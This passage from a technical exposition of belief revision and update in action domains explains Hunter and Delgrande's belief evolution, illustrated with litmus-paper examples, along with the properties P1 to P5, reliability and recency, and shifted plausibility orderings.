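|---|---|---|---|
| {Litmus} | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| {Litmus, Acid} | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ∅ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| {Acid} | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The result is { {Litmus}, {Litmus, Acid} }, so the agent believes that it is holding white litmus paper which has just been dipped in an acid or a base. According to the transition system, these are the only two of the sixteen states that are impossible after a dip. The distances depend only on how many fluents differ, not on the arrows.

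These are also the beliefs the agent started with. If it dips the paper again, it will again expect a colour, see white, and return to the same beliefs, so it could repeat the test any number of times without suspecting the paper.

Hunter and Delgrande argue that a rational agent would reason about the time before the dip. Litmus paper would have changed colour, whichever liquid was in the beaker. The paper did not, so it was never litmus paper. The agent should correct its initial beliefs accordingly and only then work out the effect of dipping, which on plain paper is nothing. It ends with

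{ ∅, {Acid} },

the belief that the paper is plain and could be in either liquid. It still has no opinion about the beaker, which is right, since dipping plain paper tests nothing.

### Five properties

Hunter and Delgrande generalise from this example to any sequence of actions Ā followed by an observation α. The set κ ⋄ Ā contains the outcomes the agent expects. If S is the set of all states, S ⋄ Ā contains every outcome the actions could have from any starting point. An observation is *expected* if it fits some state in κ ⋄ Ā, *unexpected* if it fits none of those but fits some state in S ⋄ Ā, and *impossible* if it fits no state in S ⋄ Ā.

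An expected observation only narrows down the agent's beliefs, as when the litmus paper turns red and the agent had no opinion about the liquid. An unexpected observation means the agent's initial beliefs were wrong. If an observation is impossible, either it or the agent's record of its actions is wrong, and Hunter and Delgrande trust the record.

They state five properties that the agent's final beliefs, written κ ⋄ Ā * α, should have. The expression has no brackets because it leaves open how the agent reaches those beliefs.

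| Property | In symbols | In words | Kind of observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | If S ⋄ Ā and α overlap, then κ ⋄ Ā * α ⊆ α | The agent accepts any observation that is possible after the actions. | expected, unexpected |
| P2 | If S ⋄ Ā and α do not overlap, then κ ⋄ Ā * α = κ ⋄ Ā | The agent ignores an observation that is impossible after the actions. | impossible |
| P3 | (κ ⋄ Ā) ∩ α ⊆ κ ⋄ Ā * α | The agent keeps every expected outcome that fits the observation. | expected |
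| P4 | If κ ⋄ Ā and α overlap, then κ ⋄ Ā * α ⊆ (κ ⋄ Ā) ∩ α | If some expected outcome fits, the agent adopts no other outcome. | expected |
| P5 | κ ⋄ Ā * α ⊆ S ⋄ Ā | The agent believes only in outcomes that the actions could have had. | unexpected |

P5 applies to every observation, but it adds a constraint only when the observation is unexpected. Otherwise, P2 or P4 already keeps the agent's beliefs inside κ ⋄ Ā, which is part of S ⋄ Ā.

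The agent does not expect to see the paper stay white. The step-by-step answer satisfies P1 because the paper is white in both of its states. P2 and P4 do not apply, and P3 holds because there is no expected outcome to keep. The answer violates P5 because neither state can follow a dip. Together, P1 and P5 allow only ∅ and {Acid}, the two states in Hunter and Delgrande's answer.

### When the assumptions fail

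The argument against the step-by-step answer holds only if, as Hunter and Delgrande assume, actions always have their specified effects, nothing else changes the world, and the agent knows which actions have taken place.

Suppose instead that the agent's hand slipped and the paper never touched the liquid, that somebody swapped the wet paper for a fresh piece while the agent wasn't looking, or that the beaker held pure water, a possibility the transition system leaves out, and the litmus paper didn't change color. In each case the agent really is holding white litmus paper. The step-by-step answer is right about that, and P5 makes the agent give up a true belief.

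P5 is therefore reasonable only for an agent that works alone and knows exactly what it has done. In *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories*, Hunter and Delgrande (2015) say a main limitation of their earlier work was its assumption that the agent's record of actions is always correct. They instead let the agent either reject an observation or revise its beliefs about which actions occurred.

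P2 can be harsh even when the record is right. Suppose that after the dip a colleague glances at the paper and reports that it is white litmus paper. No starting state leads to that result, so the agent must ignore the report and go on believing that the paper is red or blue. Most people would keep half of the report, perhaps accepting that the paper is white but doubting that it is litmus paper. Hunter and Delgrande concede that an agent should weaken such an observation if there is a natural way to do so. But they treat an observation as a single claim that the actual state is in a certain set, and if that claim is false, it provides no information about the states outside the set. They therefore discard the whole observation when it is the only one.

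### Would a better revision operator help?

One could reply that the extended litmus problem shows only that Hamming distance is a bad choice here. The AGM postulates allow many other orderings, and one of them might rank plain paper above white litmus paper that has just been dipped.

Adjusting the distance does not help. Hunter describes a weighted version, in which the modeller weights each fluent by how significant a difference in it would be. The white litmus states stay closer under any positive weights, even if Litmus has a very small one, because ∅ differs from each expected outcome in every fluent in which {Litmus} does, and in Litmus as well. The same holds for {Acid} compared with {Litmus, Acid}.

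An AGM operator gives the right answer if it uses a legitimate ordering made by hand, with the two states of κ ⋄ dip at the top, ∅ and {Acid} just below them, and everything else further down. Hunter and Delgrande's 2005 paper showed the failure only for Hamming distance. In the later version, they claim more carefully that revising κ ⋄ dip by α is not *guaranteed* to give the right answer, since the AGM postulates don't exclude operators that get it wrong. They say that even when a particular operator gets it right, the process "is not sound", because the operator does not encode the constraint that the final state must be a possible result of dipping.

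The handmade ordering also gives a wrong answer when the same beliefs arise in another way. Suppose somebody else comes into the room and sees a beaker with a strip of paper partly hidden behind it. They have dipped nothing, but they assume the strip is used litmus paper, blue if the beaker holds a base and red if it holds an acid. Their belief state is exactly κ ⋄ dip. Then they pick up the strip and find it is white. The natural conclusion is that nobody has used it yet, so it may well be litmus paper. An operator that takes only the belief state and the observation must treat this person and the one who dipped the paper alike, so it must give one of them a bad answer.

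Hunter gives a similar abstract example with two fluents and two actions. The actions bring an agent to the same belief state by different routes, and the same sensing action should then lead it to different conclusions. Friedman and Halpern raise a parallel objection to update. In their example, a car owner has the same beliefs about her car and its fuel tank at two times. If she then finds that fuel is missing, update makes her respond the same way both times, because it depends only on her current beliefs. But a leak may be the best explanation the first time, and by the second time she may have seen something that suggests a different one.

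The reply fails completely for impossible observations. An AGM operator must accept any observation that contains at least one state. When the colleague reports white litmus paper, revising κ ⋄ dip with any AGM operator therefore gives a subset of { {Litmus}, {Litmus, Acid} }, which violates both P2 and P5 whatever ordering is chosen.

Part of the reply still holds. Hunter and Delgrande point out that an agent can work from its current beliefs if these include a record of which states its past actions have ruled out. In the extended litmus problem, such a record would remove the top two rows of the distance table, so ∅ and {Acid} would tie at distance 2 and the agent would reach the right answer even with Hamming distance. The person who found the strip has performed no action and so has ruled nothing out, but could still conclude that it is unused litmus paper.

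### What the properties leave open

P5 can force an agent to change its initial beliefs, but it does not determine how. In Boutilier's example, the agent is sure it is dipping white paper into an acid, then sees that the paper is blue instead of red. Two states fit this observation. The state is {Blue} if the beaker held a base all along, and {Blue, Acid} if the paper was already blue, because blue paper stays blue in an acid in this transition system. Both are possible outcomes of dipping, so under the five properties the agent may believe either or leave the question open.

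Most people would say that the agent was wrong about the liquid, which it could not see, and not about the colour of the paper in its hand. Step-by-step revision with Hamming distance gives the opposite answer. The agent expected {Red, Acid}, which is at distance 2 from {Blue, Acid} and 3 from {Blue}, so it still believes the liquid is acid. In this example, that answer satisfies all five properties.

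How much P5 excludes depends on the action. If the modeller had made acid turn blue litmus paper red, as it does in reality, {Blue, Acid} could not follow a dip and only {Blue} would remain. Toggling a lamp can lead to any state, so P5 excludes nothing after a toggle.

Read literally, the properties even let an agent respond to an unexpected observation with an empty belief state, since the empty set is a subset of every set. Hunter and Delgrande offer them as a point for discussion and comparison, not as a complete theory, and note that none of them mentions minimal change. To decide whether it was wrong about the beaker or the paper, the agent needs a ranking of the states it might have started from. Hunter and Delgrande's belief evolution operators get this ranking by applying an AGM operator to the initial beliefs instead of the current ones.

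## Belief evolution: tracing observations back to the start

With Hunter and Delgrande's *belief evolution* operators, an agent uses the transition system to turn each observation into a claim about which initial states lead to it. The agent revises its initial beliefs by these claims, then recomputes the effects of its actions.

### One action and one observation

The *pre-image* of an observation α under an action sequence Ā is the set of starting states from which Ā ends inside α:

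α⁻¹(Ā) = { s : Ā leads from s to some state in α }.

We assume for now that every action has exactly one result in every state. Boutilier's agent is sure that it is dipping white paper into an acid, but then it sees that the paper is blue. This observation contains two states, {Blue} and {Blue, Acid}. Three starting states lead to one of these: {Blue} and {Blue, Acid}, which dipping leaves unchanged, and ∅, because white paper turns blue in a base. So the observation's pre-image is { ∅, {Blue}, {Blue, Acid} }.

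Suppose an agent with initial beliefs κ performs an action A and then observes α. Let κ₀ be what it should now believe about the start, and κ₁ what it should believe about the present. Then κ₁ must lie inside α and must result from performing A in κ₀, so κ₀ must lie inside the pre-image. Hunter and Delgrande add that the agent should otherwise keep as much of κ as possible, which is the purpose of AGM revision. This gives two steps:

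κ₀ = κ * α⁻¹(A)

κ₁ = κ₀ ⋄ A

In the extended litmus problem, the agent believes it has white litmus paper, dips it and sees it stay white. The table shows every set in the calculation, which revises beliefs by Hamming distance.

| Set | States in it |
|---|---|
| initial beliefs κ | {Litmus}, {Litmus, Acid} |
| observation α (the paper is white) | ∅, {Litmus}, {Acid}, {Litmus, Acid} |
| pre-image α⁻¹(dip) | ∅, {Acid} |
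| revised initial beliefs κ₀ | ∅, {Acid} |
| final beliefs κ₁ | ∅, {Acid} |

The two states with litmus paper are in the observation but not in its pre-image, because dipping would have coloured the paper. Revision keeps both remaining states, since each differs in only one fluent from a state the agent initially believed possible: ∅ from {Litmus}, and {Acid} from {Litmus, Acid}. Dipping plain paper changes nothing, so κ₁ is the same as κ₀. The agent now believes that the paper is plain and has no opinion about whether the beaker contains acid, as Hunter and Delgrande wanted.

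With any AGM operator, the agent would have concluded that the paper is plain, because the revised beliefs must include at least one state from the pre-image. The choice of operator affects only whether the agent remains undecided about the beaker. In step-by-step revision, even the conclusion about the paper depended on the operator.

The output is the whole sequence ⟨κ₀, κ₁⟩, which Hunter and Delgrande call a *belief trajectory*. It contains the agent's present beliefs about each moment, not the beliefs it held at the time. In this example, the agent now thinks it never held litmus paper. Before the dip it believed it was holding litmus paper, but the trajectory does not show this.

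### Several actions and observations

An agent that has performed actions A₁, …, Aₙ and made an observation after each of them, α₁, …, αₙ, proceeds as follows:

1. It traces each observation αᵢ back through the actions that came before it, A₁ to Aᵢ.
2. It takes the intersection of all these pre-images, which contains the starting states that fit every observation.
3. It revises its initial beliefs by the intersection.
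4. It applies the actions in order to the result.

In symbols, κ ∘ ⟨Ā, ᾱ⟩ = ⟨κ₀, κ₁, …, κₙ⟩, where ᾱ is the sequence of observations and

κ₀ = κ * ( α₁⁻¹(A₁) ∩ α₂⁻¹(A₁, A₂) ∩ … ∩ αₙ⁻¹(A₁, …, Aₙ) )

κᵢ = κ₀ ⋄ A₁ ⋄ … ⋄ Aᵢ for i from 1 to n.

The agent uses all the observations at once. Their order still matters, because the agent traces a later observation back through more actions. When another observation arrives, the agent recalculates the whole trajectory from κ.

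Boutilier's agent starts with κ = { {Acid} }. After the blue result, Hamming distance gives a tie between two explanations, ∅ and {Blue, Acid}, because each differs from {Acid} in one fluent. The agent cannot tell whether it was wrong about the liquid or about the paper, so a second observation can be useful. A modeller who thinks mistakes about the paper's colour are rarer can give Blue more weight than Acid, and the agent then concludes that the beaker held a base. Weights cannot produce this conclusion in step-by-step revision, because {Blue} differs from the expected {Red, Acid} in Red, Blue and Acid, while {Blue, Acid} differs only in Red and Blue.

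With equal weights, the agent can repeat the test. Let *retest* be the action of dipping a fresh strip of white litmus paper in the same beaker, so that Red and Blue now describe the new strip. This action leads to {Red, Acid} from every state with an acid and to {Blue} from every state with a base. The table traces the three starting states that fit the blue result.

| Starting state | After *dip* | After *retest* | Distance from {Acid} |
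|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {Blue} | {Blue} | 1 |
| {Blue, Acid} | {Blue, Acid} | {Red, Acid} | 1 |
| {Blue} | {Blue} | {Blue} | 2 |

Suppose the new strip turns red. The pre-image of this observation contains the four states with an acid, and the only one that also fits the blue result is {Blue, Acid}. The trajectory is

⟨ { {Blue, Acid} }, { {Blue, Acid} }, { {Red, Acid} } ⟩.

The agent was right about the acid, and the old strip must have been blue before it touched the liquid. Suppose instead that the new strip turns blue. Now ∅ and {Blue} fit both observations, and ∅ is closer to {Acid}, so the trajectory is

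⟨ {∅}, { {Blue} }, { {Blue} } ⟩.

The beaker held a base all along. In either case, the agent's observation after the second action determines what it should believe about the time before the first.

An agent that revises step by step with Hamming distance does badly when the new strip turns blue. After the first result, it believes it has blue paper in an acid. It expects the new strip to turn red, sees blue, and again moves to the nearest blue state, {Blue, Acid}. It now believes that a fresh white strip has turned blue in an acid, which is impossible from any starting state, and further tests would not change its mind.

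### Revision, update and the five properties

Revision and update are both special cases of belief evolution. If the only action is the null action, the pre-image of α is α, so the trajectory is ⟨κ * α, κ * α⟩, which is revision. If the observation gives no information, it contains every state, and so does its pre-image. Revising κ by the set of all states leaves κ unchanged, so the trajectory is ⟨κ, κ ⋄ A⟩, which is update.

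Hunter and Delgrande also prove that belief evolution satisfies P1 to P5, their conditions on a sequence of actions Ā followed by one observation α. The agent's final beliefs are (κ * α⁻¹(Ā)) ⋄ Ā.

Suppose that some starting state leads into α. The revised initial beliefs lie inside the pre-image, and every path from there ends in α, so the agent accepts the observation, as P1 requires. If α fits some outcome the agent expected, then κ overlaps the pre-image, and an AGM operator returns their intersection. Applying the actions to this intersection gives exactly the expected outcomes that fit α, as P3 and P4 require. P5 holds because every final state is reached by a path along Ā.

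If no starting state leads into α, the pre-image is empty. The agent then discards the observation and keeps κ ⋄ Ā, as P2 requires. The five properties alone allow an agent to end up with an empty belief state, but the operator avoids this because revising by a non-empty set never gives an empty result.

The reasoning about P3 and P4 also shows when an agent can avoid going back to the start. As long as at least one state in κ fits all the observations, revision only removes the states in κ that do not fit. Step-by-step change removes the same states, a few at a time, so the final beliefs are the same. Hunter and Delgrande prove this when a single observation follows the actions. The two methods can differ only once an observation rules out every state the agent still considers possible. The agent then needs its original beliefs and a full record of its actions and observations, so it has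 to keep them in case this happens.

The proof of P1 assumes that each action has exactly one result in every state. Hunter shows how the formula fails when an action can have more than one. In his example, a lamp is off, its fuse is intact, and toggling the switch may either turn on the lamp or break the fuse. An agent that knows all this toggles the switch and sees that the lamp is still off. The state it initially believed in can lead to a broken fuse, so that state is in the pre-image, and the agent has no reason to revise its initial beliefs. But applying the toggle to that state gives both possible results, so the agent believes that the lamp may be on even though it can see that the lamp is off.

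The observation is evidence about which result the toggle had, but the formula uses it only as evidence about the initial state. Hunter gets the right answer, a broken fuse, from another definition of belief evolution. This definition shifts the agent's plausibility ordering along the arrows, and it agrees with the formula whenever actions are deterministic.

### When observations conflict

So far, at least one starting state has fitted all the observations. Suppose that Boutilier's agent looked at the old strip before dipping it and saw that it was white. Belief evolution can include this observation by adding a null action at the beginning, and the observation's pre-image is { ∅, {Acid} }. The old strip then turned blue, which leaves only ∅. This breaks the tie between the two explanations, and the agent concludes that the beaker holds a base. If the agent then tests a new strip and it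 turns red, no starting state fits all the observations.

No starting state fits all three observations. Any two of them are compatible, so the agent can restore consistency by discarding any one.

| Discarded observation | Starting state that fits the others | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| the old strip was white | {Blue, Acid} | The old strip was blue from the start, and the liquid is an acid. |
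| the old strip turned blue | {Acid} | The agent misread the old strip, and the liquid is an acid. |
| the new strip is red | ∅ | The agent is misreading the new strip, and the liquid is a base. |

A faulty strip might be a more natural explanation, but the agent cannot draw this conclusion because Hunter and Delgrande assume that actions always have their specified effects. When actions and observations conflict, the agent always gives up an observation.

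To choose among the possibilities, they give each observation a number for its *reliability*, where a lower number means more reliable. Reliability is different from likelihood. Suppose a careful witness reports two events and a careless witness reports only the second. The careful witness's report is more reliable, even though two events together are never more likely than one alone.

The agent first finds every set of observations it could discard to restore consistency, such that putting any one of them back would bring back a conflict. It then compares these options one reliability level at a time, starting with the most reliable observations. At the first level where two options differ, one beats the other if it keeps every observation the other keeps at that level and at least one more. The options that no other option beats are the *repairs*.

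One could also discard the fewest observations possible. Hunter and Delgrande see no clear theoretical advantage to either rule, but the results can differ. In an example of Hunter's, an agent reads the temperature from several digital thermometers. Suppose that two show 20 degrees and one shows 25, and all are equally reliable. Discarding the 25 restores consistency, and so does discarding both 20s. Both options are repairs under Hunter and Delgrande's rule, because putting back any discarded reading would bring back the conflict. Only the first is a repair under the counting rule, because it discards fewer readings. Neither rule gives a temperature in between, because the agent can only keep or discard a reading.

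If no two observations are equally reliable, there is exactly one repair. The agent can find it by going through the observations from most to least reliable and keeping each one that is compatible with those already kept. Hunter and Delgrande's version of this result allows identical observations to be equally reliable, which is not quite right. Suppose someone sees that a lamp is on, toggles the switch and again sees that it is on. The two observations are identical but conflict, so if they are equally reliable, there are two repairs.

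When several repairs remain, belief evolution gives one trajectory for each of them. Hunter and Delgrande also describe a sceptical answer. The agent pools the initial belief states from all the repairs and applies the actions to the result. In the litmus example, if the three observations are equally reliable, the agent pools three starting states:

{ ∅, {Acid}, {Blue, Acid} }.

Its final belief state is { {Blue}, {Red, Acid} }. It doesn't know what is in the beaker, which seems reasonable after two tests with opposite results. But it also doesn't know whether the strip in front of it is red, because under one repair, that observation was the mistake.

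### Whether the latest observation should win

Hunter and Delgrande's 2005 paper resolved conflicts only by giving priority to more recent observations. The later version keeps *recency* as the default by setting r(αᵢ) = −i, where r is the reliability number. In the litmus example, the agent keeps the observations that the new strip is red and that the old strip turned blue. It then has to discard the observation that the old strip was white, and concludes that it mistook a blue strip for a white one.

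Under this rule, one late observation outweighs any number of earlier ones that contradict it. Hunter also gives a numerical version, in which the penalty for rejecting an observation is a power of two that grows with the observation's position in the sequence.

Delgrande also co-wrote the best-known criticism of recency. In *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006) argued that there is no reason to favour recent information about a world that has not changed. In their example, someone who missed a party comes home to three telephone messages in which friends independently describe it, and the order of the messages is irrelevant. Historians often have reason to prefer older reports of an ancient event, because the writers of those reports lived closer to it. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang accept that recency makes sense when the world may change in ways nobody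 predicted, since an old report may then be out of date.

Belief evolution concerns a changing world, but the world changes only through actions that the agent knows about, and tracing the observations back removes the effects of those actions. The pre-images are therefore all claims about the same initial state. As with the messages on the answering machine, a later one does not deserve more trust just because it is later. Recency would be easier to defend if somebody might have changed the liquid between the two tests, but Hunter and Delgrande assume that nobody did.

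They present recency as a convention that simplifies their examples, and they cite the criticism of it. Their framework also doesn't require recency, because the modeller can base the reliability numbers on anything, such as the quality of the light when the agent looked at each strip.

Delgrande and colleagues propose treating repeated revision as *prioritized merging*, in which an agent combines pieces of information of different reliability. If each piece has its own reliability level, the agent can use linear merging, which starts with the most reliable piece and adds each further piece in order if it is consistent with those already accepted. Belief evolution uses the same procedure to repair a strictly ranked sequence of observations. Delgrande and colleagues also assign a reliability level to the agent's prior beliefs, so a well-founded belief can outweigh a doubtful observation. In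 belief evolution, even the least reliable observation takes priority over the initial beliefs.

Their conditions for prioritized merging also make priority strict, so no number of less reliable reports can outweigh a more reliable one. They suggest relaxing this in later work, so that enough repetitions of a report could override a contradictory report one level above it. This would also help when more recent observations take priority, since an agent may then have to believe one late glance over a hundred earlier ones.

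Discarding observations one at a time preserves more of them than some other methods do. Friedman and Halpern (1996), in *Belief Revision*, describe Boutilier's approach to repeated revision. When a new observation contradicts the agent's beliefs, the agent cancels the most recent observation that conflicts with the new one, along with everything observed between the two. Suppose an agent in an unchanging room learns that the door is closed, then that the lamp is on, then that the window is open, and finally that the lamp is off. On Boutilier's approach, the agent keeps the observation about the door but loses the one about the window, which has nothing to do with the lamp. With belief evolution and recency, it discards only the observation that the lamp was on.

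### Discarding or weakening an observation

Belief evolution keeps or discards each observation as a whole. Suppose a colleague reports that the lamp is on and the door is closed, and the agent then sees that the lamp is off. If the colleague made a single report, the agent discards all of it, including the evidence about the door. If the colleague made separate reports about the lamp and the door, the agent keeps the one about the door. When nothing conflicts, dividing the report in two makes no difference, because the pre-image of "lamp on and door closed" is the intersection of the two separate pre-images.

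Delgrande and colleagues criticise the same feature in linear merging. They prove that, when observations are strictly ranked, linear merging is the only method that satisfies their main conditions plus one more. This extra condition, which Darwiche and Pearl had proposed for repeated revision, requires an agent to ignore an observation completely if it contradicts a more reliable one. Delgrande and colleagues consider it debatable.

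Without this condition, the agent can use other methods. For example, it can take the states that fit the more reliable observation and choose those with the smallest Hamming distance from the less reliable one. In the lamp and door example, it then believes that the lamp is off and the door is closed.

Belief evolution already treats initial beliefs in this way. If the agent had initially believed that the lamp was on and the door closed, and had then seen that the lamp was off, revision with Hamming distance would have preserved its belief about the door. So the agent gives up less of an initial assumption than of a colleague's report with the same content. This is hard to justify, since a report is usually based on better evidence.

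Hunter and Delgrande discard whole observations because they hold that a false claim provides no information, which is sometimes true. If a colleague was wrong about the lamp because they were looking into a different room, their report about the door is worthless too, but if they misread the position of the switch, their report about the door is still as reliable as before. The set of states in an observation does not show which kind of mistake occurred, so any general rule for weakening observations will sometimes keep too much.

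Modellers who want the agent to keep more of a report can divide it into parts with null actions between them, so that the agent can discard each part separately. Hunter also describes a version of belief evolution in which the agent discards nothing. The agent revises its initial beliefs by each pre-image in turn, from the earliest observation to the latest, instead of intersecting the pre-images. If later observations are not always more reliable, it goes from the least reliable to the most reliable. This requires a revision operator that produces a new plausibility ordering each time as well as a new set of beliefs, and how much of an early observation the agent keeps depends on how the operator changes the ordering.

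## Plausibility orderings under actions and repeated observations

An agent that uses belief evolution goes back to its initial beliefs whenever an observation surprises it, so it needs a full record of its actions and observations. Hunter and Delgrande proved that the same operators can also be described forward in time. In this description, the agent keeps its whole plausibility ordering and updates it after each action by moving every state, including those it does not believe in, along the action's transitions. When it makes an observation, it picks the most plausible states that fit, as an AGM operator does in a static world.

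### Moving the ordering along the arrows

Boutilier's agent is sure that it has white paper and an acid. Suppose it ranks every other state by Hamming distance from {Acid}, with levels numbered from 0, the most plausible. The table shows which starting states lead to each outcome of dipping the paper.

| State after dipping | Starting states that lead to it | Best level among them |
|---|---|---|
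| {Red, Acid} | {Acid} at level 0, {Red, Acid} at level 1 | 0 |
| {Blue} | ∅ at level 1, {Blue} at level 2 | 1 |
| {Blue, Acid} | {Blue, Acid} at level 1 | 1 |
| {Red} | {Red} at level 2 | 2 |
| {Red, Blue, Acid} | {Red, Blue, Acid} at level 2 | 2 |
| {Red, Blue} | {Red, Blue} at level 3 | 3 |
| ∅ and {Acid} | none | – |

Before looking, the agent believes the state is {Red, Acid}, the only outcome at level 0. If it then sees blue paper, the most plausible states that fit are {Blue} and {Blue, Acid}, which tie at level 1. Belief evolution gives the same two states. The shifted ordering still reflects what the agent thought plausible before it dipped the paper. Hunter and Delgrande consider this right, since acting does not change how likely the starting states were.

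Their theorem concerns an action A followed by an observation α. An operator is a belief evolution operator if and only if every belief state κ has a plausibility ordering ≤κ, with κ as its top level, such that the agent's final beliefs are

min(α, ≤κ⋄A) if A can lead into α, and κ ⋄ A otherwise.

Here ≤κ⋄A is the shifted ordering. Hunter and Delgrande describe the result as essentially a corollary of Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem for AGM revision. The result also covers several actions followed by one observation, because a sequence of actions behaves like a single action with its own arrows, but it does not cover several observations, because Hunter and Delgrande give no postulates for the reliability of an observation.

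### Actions that merge states

The theorem depends on how the shifted ordering ranks outcomes that can be reached from more than one starting state. A starting state is a *predecessor* of the outcome it leads to. Hunter and Delgrande's printed definition ranks outcome s₁ at least as high as outcome s₂ if some predecessor of s₁ is at least as plausible as some predecessor of s₂. This works for toggling a lamp, where every outcome has exactly one predecessor.

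The printed definition fails when an outcome has several predecessors. Let s₁ have predecessors at levels 0 and 5, and let s₂ have one predecessor, at level 3. By the definition, s₁ ranks at least as high as s₂ because 0 is better than 3, and s₂ ranks at least as high as s₁ because 3 is better than 5. They therefore tie, and an agent that learns that the actual state is s₁ or s₂ cannot choose between them. Under belief evolution, the agent selects s₁, because the pre-image of {s₁, s₂} contains all three predecessors, revision keeps only the one at level 0, and the action takes it to s₁. The theorem therefore requires the ordering to select s₁ alone.

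The litmus problem has the same defect. {Red, Acid} has a predecessor at level 1, the state in which the paper was already red, and {Blue} also has one, ∅, so the two outcomes tie under the printed definition. An agent that was sure the solution was acidic would then lose that belief by dipping the paper, before observing anything.

The printed relation is also not always an ordering, because it can fail to be transitive. If we add an outcome s₃ with a single predecessor at level 1, then s₂ ranks at least as high as s₁, and s₁ at least as high as s₃, but s₂ does not rank at least as high as s₃.

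The theorem holds if the ordering gives each outcome the level of its best predecessor, as in the last column of the table, and leaves out states that have no predecessor. Let m be the best level in the pre-image of α. Revision keeps the states of the pre-image at level m, and the action takes them to the states in α that have a predecessor at level m. No state in α has a better predecessor, since every predecessor of a state in α belongs to the pre-image. So the agent ends up with exactly the states in α whose best predecessor is at level m, which are the most plausible states of α in the shifted ordering.

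Leaving out the unreachable states also affects what the agent believes. In the extended litmus problem, for example, {Litmus} cannot follow a dip. The printed relation does not compare {Litmus} with any state, so no state is more plausible than it. If {Litmus} is left in and "most plausible" means that no state is more plausible, an agent that sees white paper goes back to believing that it may be holding white litmus paper.

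### Whether the present is enough

Hunter and Delgrande point out that belief change may depend on more than the present, even if the transition system is Markovian. The person who dipped a strip of paper and the person who found one behind the beaker had the same belief state and saw the same white strip, but they should draw different conclusions. So belief change also depends on the past if the present consists only of a belief state.

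However, the two people have different plausibility orderings. After the dip, one person's ordering excludes the possibility that the litmus paper is white. The person who found the strip considers this possible but less plausible than some alternatives. An agent that keeps an ordering therefore has enough information to distinguish the two cases.

In *Ranking Functions for Belief Change*, Hunter (2014) applies this idea to ranking functions instead of orderings. After an action, each state takes the lowest rank among its predecessors, and a state with no predecessor takes rank ∞. Revision adds ranks, and ∞ plus any number is ∞, so no observation can make the agent believe in a state that its actions have ruled out. This guarantees P5, the property that the agent believes only in possible outcomes of its actions. A later action can make such a state possible again. For example, closing a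 door gives rank ∞ to every state in which the door is open, and reopening it gives those states finite ranks. Hunter calls this kind of belief change Markovian because the new ranking depends only on the old ranking and the latest event.

Delgrande, in *Considerations on Belief Revision in an Action Theory*, has the same aim. After each action, the agent keeps the shifted ordering, with each outcome at the level of its best predecessor, and the set S ⋄ A of states that the action could have led to. Before revising by an observation, it removes every state outside that set. Delgrande proves that

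(κ * α⁻¹(A)) ⋄ A = (κ ⋄ A) * (α ∩ (S ⋄ A)),

where the revision on the right uses the shifted ordering. The left side is belief evolution and the right side never mentions the starting state.

The shifted ordering could save a lot of computation. Suppose that working out an action forwards, working it out backwards and revising each take one unit of work. Delgrande calculates that n actions with an observation after each take n(n + 2) units by belief evolution and 3n by the shifted ordering. For a hundred actions, that is 10,200 units by belief evolution and 300 by the shifted ordering. Delgrande admits that this comparison is a little misleading, since both methods need n revisions and a revision is usually the step that takes the most computation.

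The agent does lose its beliefs about the past. When Boutilier's agent saw its first strip turn blue and a fresh one turn red, it believed that the first strip had been blue all along. An agent with only a present ordering concludes that the beaker holds an acid and has no belief about what the first strip looked like at the start. Delgrande accepts that some problems require reasoning about earlier circumstances, and recommends the shifted ordering for the others.

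### Several observations in a row

An agent that may face further surprises has to rearrange its whole ordering after an observation, not just pick out the best states. Delgrande's equation holds for whole orderings if the agent uses *lexicographic revision*. On observing α, the agent ranks every state in α above every state outside α and keeps the existing order within each group. The table shows the ordering of Boutilier's agent through both strips, with semicolons between levels.

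| Event | Ordering, from most to least plausible |
|---|---|
| *dip* | {Red, Acid}; {Blue} and {Blue, Acid}; {Red} and {Red, Blue, Acid}; {Red, Blue} |
| sees blue | {Blue} and {Blue, Acid}; {Red, Acid}; {Red} and {Red, Blue, Acid}; {Red, Blue} |
| *retest* | {Blue} and {Red, Acid} |

The fresh strip can only end up in the state {Blue} or {Red, Acid}, and the two are equally plausible. If the strip is red, the agent believes that the beaker holds an acid, and if it is blue, a base. Belief evolution gives the same final beliefs.

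The match is general. By Delgrande's equation, rearranging the ordering after an action gives the same result as rearranging the initial ordering by the observation's pre-image and then acting. Applying the equation repeatedly therefore moves every rearrangement back to the initial ordering. There, lexicographic revision by one pre-image after another ranks highest the states that fit the newest observation, then among those any that fit the next newest, and so on. Belief evolution resolves conflicting observations in the same way when it treats newer observations as more reliable. An agent can therefore discard its history and still reach the same present beliefs as belief evolution after any sequence of actions and observations, provided that it ignores observations that its actions make impossible.

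This depends on recency. If an early, careful observation should outweigh a late, careless one, the agent has to rank the late one below the early one, but the plausibility ordering doesn't record which observation produced which part of it.

Delgrande sees no reason to favour observations just because they are recent, and suggests another way to handle several observations. The agent carries each one forward through all the later actions, combines the results, and revises its shifted beliefs once. But this can lose information when an action leads from different states to the same state. Suppose an agent believes that a lamp is on and its switch works, but that if the lamp is off, the switch is probably broken. It sees that the lamp is off and then performs "switch the lamp on", which has no effect if the switch is broken. It should expect the lamp to stay off, but this method leads it to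 believe the lamp is on.

Carrying "the lamp is off" forward through the action turns it into "either the switch works and the lamp is on, or the switch is broken and the lamp is off". The agent originally believed that the switch worked and the lamp was on, and this possibility is still at the top of its shifted ordering, so it concludes that the lamp is now on. An agent that rearranges its ordering when it sees that the lamp is off avoids this mistake, because it moves the states in which the lamp is on down before it acts. An abstract example of Delgrande's has the same structure and shows that acting and then revising by the carried-forward information can give a different answer from revising first and then acting.

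### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

If every action is the null action, belief evolution becomes a method for repeated revision in an unchanging world. Hunter and Delgrande wanted it to behave well there, since an agent that uses it may meet such a case "by accident". With recency, an agent that observes α and then β ends with

κ * (α ∩ β) if α and β overlap, and κ * β otherwise.

The usual standard for repeated revision is a set of four postulates by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. In the table, κ * α * β means the agent's beliefs after observing α and then β. The last column gives each postulate's equivalent condition on how observing α rearranges the ordering.

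| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Condition on the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If β ⊆ α, then κ * α * β = κ * β | A more specific observation makes the earlier one redundant. | States in α keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If α and β do not overlap, then κ * α * β = κ * β | If the observations contradict each other, the later one prevails. | States outside α keep their order among themselves. |
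| C3 | If κ * β ⊆ α, then κ * α * β ⊆ α | If β alone would make the agent believe α, it also believes α after observing α and then β. | A state in α that was more plausible than one outside α stays more plausible. |
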